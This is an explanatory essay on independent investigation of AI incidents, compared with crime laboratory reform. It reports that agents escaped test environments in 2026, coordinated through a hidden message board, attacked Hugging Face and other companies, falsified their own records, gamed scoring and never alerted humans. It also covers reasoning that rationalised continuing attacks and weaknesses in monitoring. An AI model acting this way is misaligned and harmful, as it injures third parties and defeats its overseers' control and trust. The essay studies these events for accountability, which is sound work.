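# Independent investigation of AI incidents: what crime laboratory reform shows

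## What an AI incident investigation involves, and who has a stake in it

When an AI system causes harm or nearly does, an incident investigation tries to establish what the system did, why it did it, and what would prevent a repeat. The company that built the system usually holds most of the evidence and understands the system best, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. Police forces that run their own crime laboratories have faced a similar conflict of interest for decades, and their scandals and reforms provide a long record of which safeguards worked and which failed.

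### Incidents, agents, transcripts and root causes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside the limits set for it in a way that could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the definitions in use differ on whether to count events that caused no harm. The European Union's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, count only events that have already caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also counts near misses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires actual harm in three of its four categories, while the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring and so raises the risk of a catastrophe. A law's definition determines what developers have to report. The wider definition is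 more useful to investigators, because a near miss can have the same causes as a disaster and they can learn from it without the same harm. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler sets an agent to work on its unpaid invoices. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps, and this one can search files and operate the accounting software. It is allowed to read the accounts but not to pay anyone. The totals do not balance, so the agent searches the company's files and finds an administrator's password in an old script. It logs in and pays eleven invoices, two of them fraudulent, which brings the balance to zero.

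The transcript records each command in that run, each reply from the software and, if the developer kept it, the model's written reasoning. An investigator might read there that the job is finished only when the balance is zero. That would be a strong clue but not proof, because written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

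A root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened and which could produce similar incidents if it stays in place. An incident usually has more than one. Ezell and colleagues describe a chain of system factors, which come from training and design; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The last term does not imply that the model has a humanlike mind. In the invoice case, training may have rewarded finished tasks too heavily, somebody left a password in a script, and the agent treated a ban on payments as an obstacle. An investigator who stops at the password will recommend deleting it, without examining how training affects what the same model does for every other customer whose task has no permitted solution.

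### The steps of an investigation

An investigation opens when somebody notices that something went wrong and decides that it deserves an inquiry, which can take a while. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were behind it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The victim, the developer and a public authority may each open their own inquiry, and nothing guarantees that they will share their findings.

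The next step is to set the scope, meaning the questions, dates and systems the investigation will cover. If investigators may examine only how the agent got the password, they cannot make findings about training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has proposed a much broader list of questions. According to The Decoder, it covers which models took part and under what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive anyone, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, which training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fix addresses the cause. METR expects an inquiry on that scale to take weeks or months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI allowed outside investigators a much narrower scope. Kahn reported in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy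 Network compared this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the inquiry into a crash, which he thought would make the public furious.

Investigators need the transcripts, the documents on how the developer trained and later changed the model, details of the tools, and ideally the model itself, so that they can run the events again. They need to collect this evidence quickly because some of it soon disappears. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes collecting evidence in order of how fast it disappears, from the working memory of a running model to the records of its training. A developer can also update a model without announcing it, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce the original behaviour.

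Investigators use the evidence to work out what happened, then form hypotheses about the causes. They test these by running the model again with one thing changed, for example with the same invoices but no password, or with a set of invoices that does balance. In a large incident, nobody can read all the material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face attack as outside investigators and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents running on a model that had taken part in the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the team did not believe the model had deceived them, but had no way to confirm this.

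Checking a finding means asking whether a second person, starting from the same evidence, would reach the same answer. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked their AI analysts' work as far as they could. One agent had missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The researchers expect that other errors remain.

The last step is publication, and someone has to decide what to leave out of the report. Some omissions are legitimate, because transcripts can contain customers' data, working attack methods and trade secrets. The agreement with an outside investigator may let the developer decide, by giving it a redaction right, which is the right to remove material from the investigator's report.

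### Who wants what from the findings

In the invoice case the developer is a suspect, because its training may have caused the payments. It also holds the evidence, since the transcripts are on its servers, and it is the leading expert, since only its staff know how they trained the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun show why the last two roles matter with an invented case of their own, in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match its logs against its prompts but cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs, has to reason from a substitute model, and reaches a conclusion that deserves much less confidence. An inquiry that shut the developer out would therefore lose its best source. The practical problem is deciding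 which decisions the developer should keep and which it should hand over.

The developer's most obvious interest is in limiting its liability. A person who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), and anything an inquiry records may end up in court. The findings can also affect release dates. A fault in a test environment may take days to fix, while a fault in training can delay a model that is central to the company's plans for the year. The developer also has trade secrets to protect. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty passages of raw model reasoning. The investigators stated that no cut affected their conclusions unless they had noted it. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a cut protected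 a trade secret or hid something embarrassing that could put off customers, recruits and investors. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of what they find. But a developer also has a reason to learn why its agents misbehaved, because otherwise they will probably do it again.

Victims want compensation, and they often hold evidence that the developer lacks. In its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. But a victim may also have made the intrusion easier, as the wholesaler did with its password, and would then prefer the report to focus on the intruder.

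Public bodies can also have a stake in an investigation. Testers from the British government's AI Security Institute were working on Anthropic's Mythos model when one of the most serious incidents of the summer occurred, Kahn notes, so a British state inquiry into it would have had to examine the state's own conduct. Elected politicians have elections to consider, although that does not make their questions bad. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the Hugging Face attack and wanted answers by 1 October, in the run-up to the November elections.

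A rival company gains when a competitor looks careless. But if the fault lies in a training method that the whole industry uses, the rival has the same reason as the developer to prefer a narrow finding. Firms that sell protection against misbehaving agents have reason to prefer an alarming finding. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, discloses that its authors work for a company that sells agent-security products, and that this conflict of interest bears on what they collected and how they classified the cases.

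Outside investigators depend on developers inviting them back. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this. They write that METR's work relies on good relations with companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again. They say these considerations influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators also bring convictions, and it would be hard to find someone with the necessary skills and no prior view. Cotra, for example, earlier led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Someone who has spent years on the dangers of AI may recognise a pattern early or see one that is not there, while someone who has spent years dismissing those dangers may miss a real one.

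### Structural independence and personal honesty

An investigation is structurally independent when no party with a stake in the findings controls the investigator's budget, appointment, scope, evidence or publication. The contract or law under which the investigator works sets these terms, so anyone who can read it can check them. Structural independence is different from personal honesty, which means that the investigator reports what she believes the evidence shows. An honest investigator working on a developer's terms will give true answers, but only to the developer's questions and from the records the developer supplied. Structural independence is not enough by itself either, because a dishonest or merely stubborn investigator can ruin an inquiry that nobody else controls.

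A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI had the power to redact it. The reader added that the investigators obviously knew this and had acknowledged it. "In any sense" goes too far, since the three investigators took no payment from OpenAI and published unflattering findings about it. But the comment is right about scope, evidence and publication, and vouching for the investigators' good character would not answer it.

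The argument over crime laboratories has been about the same distinction. A crime laboratory examines physical or digital evidence for criminal cases. Its examiners compare fingerprints and bullets, identify drugs and analyse DNA, then write reports and testify in court. The National Academies' *The Forensic Science Community and the Need for Integrated Governance* gives a sequence much like that of an AI inquiry, with steps for gathering information, investigating the scene, analysing, interpreting and reporting. In the United States, many public laboratories belong to a police department or a prosecutor's office, which pays the examiners, sends them the evidence and hopes for a conviction.

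*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Academies review ordered by Congress, recommended that Congress fund states and cities to remove every public laboratory from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. The recommendation did not depend on finding examiners dishonest, and the committee saw no reason to doubt that many forensic scientists practise ethically. *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*, also from the National Academies, explained that a separate laboratory could set its own budget priorities and resolve the cultural pressures that arise when scientists and police have different missions.

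Crime laboratories are a useful comparison for AI because the two share the features that bear on independence. In both, skilled people interpret evidence that outsiders can hardly check, and the organisation in charge would prefer one answer to another. Crime laboratories also have a record of outcomes. DNA testing revealed that faulty forensic analysis may have helped to convict innocent people, and auditors have sometimes found a whole laboratory unreliable. Detroit, for example, closed its laboratory after an independent audit found that one in ten ballistics reports was wrong or false, as a U.S. senator recalled in *Senate Hearing 111-224*. Researchers have also run experiments, including one in which fingerprint examiners changed their decisions when the information about the case changed.

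### Which way the pressure pushes

Pressure from police tends to push a laboratory towards finding guilt, while pressure from a developer tends to push investigators towards finding that a fault is minor or will not recur. The characteristic error of a police laboratory is therefore a false match that helps to send an innocent person to prison. The error to expect from a developer's inquiry is a missed fault, which stays in the model and turns up again with the next customer. Misses are harder to discover, because a wrongly convicted person protests and may find a lawyer, but nobody protests when investigators fail to look for a root cause.

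In the invoice case, the convenient finding is the password, and because that finding is also true, nobody has to lie to reach it. Experts disagree in a similar way about the real incidents of 2026. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one expert stresses the human decisions, since people built agents to find software exploits, put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments, and got the behaviour they had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research organisation Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which suggests a more persistent problem than one company's quirk. Both may be right about the same event. To find out how much weight each explanation deserves, an investigator has to run the models in other settings and search the training data, which requires either the developer's permission or the legal power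 to proceed without it.

The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which was hardly enough time to settle either question, so the omission does not prove anything about OpenAI's motives. However, a developer hoping that the fault was a one-off would choose to leave out the same questions.

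These directions are tendencies and can reverse. When the suspect is a police officer, a police laboratory has reason to find too little, much as a developer does. A developer may be tempted to exaggerate, since a frightening account of what its model did also advertises what the model can do. A forensic study showing that experts lean towards the side that employs them is therefore directly relevant to AI, but a reform designed only to prevent false matches may do nothing about a cause that nobody looked for.

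## How the agent incidents of 2026 were investigated

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment without internet access. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the permitted way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on this message board. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and copied some private data.

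OpenAI's own technical report describes how the incident was discovered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems set off an alarm, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were looking for the same intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

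METR had been working on how outsiders should examine such a case and, according to its list of publications, released its proposal on 28 July. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. That evening, two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, started work at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to stay for two days.

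### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally, used them only for testing, or never intended them for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
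6. Did different instances of the models collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, while OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was a fair question, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. It is also the question most likely to shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

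The agreement left out three other subjects METR had proposed: the broader pattern, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had good reason to ask about a pattern, because according to The Decoder, its May report, which drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators could not assess whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

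OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* points out that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, activity that fell outside the agreement.

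The investigators talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had by then deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the incident with one condition changed to see whether the agents still misbehaved. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests almost entirely on what the agents wrote and did during the original incident.

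METR took no payment but did accept free API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models. The team spent roughly $400,000 worth in six days, mostly on AI agents that read transcripts. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, according to its own funding update, so it hardly needed the credits to keep operating. It depended on OpenAI in a more practical way, because the team needed to process far more text than an ordinary customer is allowed to. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute over the three visits and switched off filters that had been interfering with the analysis. A less cooperative developer could have severely slowed the inquiry by leaving the limit and filters in place, even if it granted every request for evidence.

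The publication terms guaranteed the investigators only the right to describe the broad scope and conditions of their engagement. OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. One passage marked as removed concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model, and the published report comes no closer to the root cause than that.

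OpenAI also commented on the drafts more generally, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They acknowledge that wanting developers to remain willing to give outsiders access influenced their judgment as they did this. Emphasis largely determines which findings journalists and politicians pick up from a long report, and readers cannot tell which passages would have been sharper if the investigators had not worried about being invited back.

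### What the return visits changed

The inquiry would have been much weaker if it had ended after two days as planned. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full contents of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

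On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said they were willing to go ahead without it as long as their report clearly described the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue the analysis.

To measure the gap during this second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the authors of only three of them in its transcripts. The next draft therefore included a warning that the investigators might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the team back a third time.

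On 15 and 16 August the team received nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which it already had. This time OpenAI had chosen them with a simple search rule that the investigators could inspect, and the new set covered most of what had been missing. The investigators could now follow the large group projects from beginning to end, and they learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also discovered that a label they had mistaken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. All the graphs in the published report, and most of the analysis, come from the third visit.

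In mid-August, OpenAI supplied much of what it had declined to collect at the start of the month. Its motives are not on record. The investigators credit it with openness, and it did check their sampling test instead of disputing it. But continuing to decline had also become less attractive, because the investigators were going to publish a statement that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, and the agreement protected their right to describe the terms on which they had worked. The right to state the inquiry's limits publicly may have helped to widen the inquiry.

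The team also could not look anything up between visits, when it worked on the report away from OpenAI's offices. A few anecdotes in the published version carry a note that the investigators could not confirm how the episode ended.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers a longer period and includes several facts that the investigators had no mandate to pursue.

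OpenAI traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. Within days, agents with similar problems were leaving each other notes. By 26 May some had got onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the service broke down under the agents' activity, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and made some repairs, but the managers in charge of incident response did not see the importance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face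 incident began the next day.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these signals. It concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. An outside investigator would have wanted to ask who knew what in May and why nobody acted, but those questions were off limits, either because of the dates or because the agreement excluded safeguards.

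Two other facts in OpenAI's report make the choice of dates look more important than it might have seemed in July. First, agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI says this happened in unrelated research work and that it has no evidence of a connection with the later attack. Second, the internal research model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so training may have rewarded the habits that later caused the damage. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain some of what they did, but following it up was out of scope.

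The two reports also differ in how they explain the attack. In its introduction, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluations. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents were already sure their tasks had no solution and were trying to trick the scorer into passing them. AI analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the scoring system and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The difference matters for prevention because fixing the broken tasks removes the occasion for cheating but not the willingness to cheat. OpenAI does discuss this problem later in its report as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

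OpenAI writes that it engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings". It also lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after a breach, partly because this lets them argue that the work is legally privileged and that they need not hand it over in court. The arrangement is no reason to doubt CrowdStrike's competence, but an expert who works for the suspect's lawyers is in a different position from one who publishes under her own name. OpenAI's description does not specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any.

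The METR team also did not check OpenAI's report. They had not seen it before publication, and their agreement did not include confirming its claims. OpenAI had read every draft the METR team wrote, and acknowledges that the team's work informed its own analysis.

### The criticism and the replies

Most critics blamed OpenAI rather than the three investigators. One reader on LessWrong, commenting on the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought the investigators had done "a great job" under the circumstances, and blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not offer it. Peter Wildeford's comparison with an aircraft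 manufacturer rests on the same objection. In *Think people hate AI now*, Jasper Jackson listed a critique that he and Celia Ford had written for the newsletter Transformer, headlined "The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem".

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the operation. US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the report in a letter of 9 September to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agreed period was two and a half weeks, but almost all the transcripts came from the seven days starting on 7 July, so the newspaper's figure of one week fits the evidence that the investigators saw.

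Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and why the data covered such a short period. He also raised other researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Neither August report would have led the public to expect this. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known of this activity by June and had cut off the agents' access. Wijk and colleagues had seen signs of communication through outside services, but judged it a small minority of the messages relevant to the attack. Both findings can be correct, because an inquiry into one week and one victim could easily miss a website that mattered at other times. But if the researchers are right about June, OpenAI knew of relevant activity that the terms of the investigation kept the investigators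 from seeing.

Blumenthal also had a complaint about future investigations. On 3 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself described as "less monitorable" than earlier models. Safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face inquiry, warned that technical changes to how the model reasons could make another such investigation harder. The METR team had drawn much of its evidence from the agents' written reasoning, so permission to read transcripts will be less useful if future models write down less of their reasoning.

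The investigators' main reply is that OpenAI expanded their access. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them return twice and made time for their questions during an unusually busy period. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The investigation also produced valuable findings that are unflattering to OpenAI, which counts against any suspicion that the company's redactions had removed the report's substance. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and then carried on, sometimes on the grounds that their peers were doing it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

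They also argue that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable, and the timing supports them. The team was reading transcripts while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and it published 44 days after the attack ended. A slower negotiation might have produced better terms, but the public would have had only OpenAI's version in the meantime, while policymakers were already reacting to the attack.

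Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". This supports the investigators, since without a restricted inquiry there would probably have been no outside inquiry at all. It is also the critics' best point, because OpenAI could have refused every extension that the team praised.

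The invitations continued. In October METR published the results of another project, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several. The August report had evidently not ended the relationship, but it is impossible to say whether a blunter report would have.

### Anthropic's four incidents

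OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July with tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Irregular, an outside testing partner, had built each exercise, and Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

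In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into another firm's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. None of the victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed. A fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, came to light only in August.

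Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having AI agents search 141,006 test runs. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across while gathering records for METR's outside review. Preparing for the review therefore exposed the fourth incident, which was in those transcripts, before the reviewers had started work. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that hardly any other developer could run a search this large, and that legal duties to report an incident start only when the company knows about it.

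Anthropic's explanation changed along with the count. In July it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. It reasoned that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had, arguably reasonably, believed it. Its evidence for this belief was that Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were. It now also attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, with biased reasoning meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

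Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments of a kind that the METR team could not do at OpenAI. Its researchers edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5 and restarted the model at various points in the original run. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed pieces of that evidence, without the preceding history, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system.

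In July Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped on its own, and found this cautiously encouraging. When the researchers used the same method to rerun that episode, the model continued its attack in most of the new runs, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a definitive root cause.

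The Next Web drew a different conclusion from the September evidence. It stressed that all four incidents came from one partner's tests, and called them a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic agrees that none of them would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The open connection is equivalent to the password in the invoice case. But isolation would not have changed how the models respond to evidence that they should stop.

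Anthropic carried out this reassessment itself, on its own models and with experiments it chose. To its credit, it reached a less comfortable answer than before. This shows that an internal inquiry can correct a convenient first finding, but also that such a finding can sound confident and still need correcting.

Anthropic's outside investigation took longer to arrange than OpenAI's. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was in talks with METR, and it was still planning the review at the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By the time of the September assessment, the two had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. Anthropic says it gives METR wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets METR speak to employees, who may share confidential information. In July it had also mentioned letting METR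 run the relevant models. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it.

On paper, these terms remove several of the restrictions that critics objected to at OpenAI. METR may look beyond the dates of the incidents, so it can investigate whether they belong to a pattern, and eight weeks is much longer than six days. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but an extension requires mutual consent, so either side can refuse one. Anthropic's summary of the agreement also does not mention who decides what METR may publish.

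In a follow-up letter, Casar and other members of the US House of Representatives asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished. They also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, which they wrote the company's first response had not addressed.

On 23 November, METR's list of publications contained no report on the Anthropic incidents. It included three other works on Anthropic from the same autumn, a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of the company's risk report.

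## How irrelevant information changes forensic judgments

The METR and Redwood investigators read transcripts in OpenAI's offices and, between readings, talked to OpenAI's staff about what had happened. Even an honest investigator may read an ambiguous passage differently because of what she has just heard. This is called contextual bias, a change in judgment caused by information irrelevant to the question the examiner was asked. A suspect's confession, for example, is task-irrelevant information for a fingerprint examiner, because it cannot alter the ridges on a finger. Psychologists have tested what happens when examiners are given such information.

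### Fingerprint experts and their own old cases

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, which is a often smudged mark from a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. The psychologist Itiel Dror wondered whether examiners would stand by their old matches if they saw the same prints again but were told a different story about the case. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that Dave Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain they would and urged Dror not to waste his time.

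In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the following twelve months, without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert the pair from their own old case and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case, a famous mistake. The experts were told to ignore this story and look only at the prints, and they could take as long as they liked.

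One expert again found a match. Three now decided that the prints definitely came from different people, and one thought there was too little detail to tell.

Five experts is a very small sample, and the story was extreme. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many experts and nobody else had changed a decision, roughly one expert in ten would still have proved susceptible. But this holds only if the story caused all four changes. Experts sometimes change their minds without prompting, and the experiment had no comparison pairs to show how often.

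Dror and Charlton added those in a second experiment, also published in 2006. Six experts each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. The expert had judged four of the pairs to be matches and four to be exclusions, meaning that the prints came from different people. Half of the pairs came with no background information. The others came with the kind of remark police routinely make, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The remark always suggested the opposite of the expert's earlier decision.

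| Earlier decision | Story | Number of decisions | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suggested different people | 12 | 4 |
| Exclusion | None | 12 | 1 |
| Exclusion | Suggested a match | 12 | 0 |

The experts changed four of 24 decisions when they were given a story and two when they were not. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. One expert made three of the six changes, and five of the six involved pairs that independent examiners had rated as difficult.

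The last row of the table shows that no expert changed an exclusion to a match after hearing a story that pointed to guilt. The two experiments suggest that context can lead experts to give up a correct match, but they don't show it producing a false match, the error that sends innocent people to prison. This gap in the evidence matters less for AI, because the error to expect from a developer's inquiry is a missed fault, which is much like giving up a correct match.

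The difficulty of the comparison also mattered in an earlier experiment by the same group, with 27 university students. When the prints were clear, stories and photographs of violent crimes made no real difference to the students' answers. When the prints were ambiguous, the students declared a match in 47% of cases without this material and 58% with it. The figure rose to 66% when the researchers also flashed the words "guilty" and "same" on the screen too briefly for the students to notice. The conditions always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the increase.

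### A DNA mixture

DNA evidence largely deserves its reputation for objectivity when a sample comes from one person. When a sample mixes several people's DNA, an analyst has to judge which peaks on a chart belong to whom. For *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) obtained the charts from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had accepted a plea bargain and named other men, who denied taking part. His testimony was inadmissible under state law without corroboration, so the prosecution badly needed the DNA evidence. The analysts in the case reported that they could not exclude the men he had named.

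Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts and the technical details to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, but didn't tell them about the plea bargain. For one suspect, only one analyst agreed with the original finding. Four called the evidence inconclusive, and twelve excluded him.

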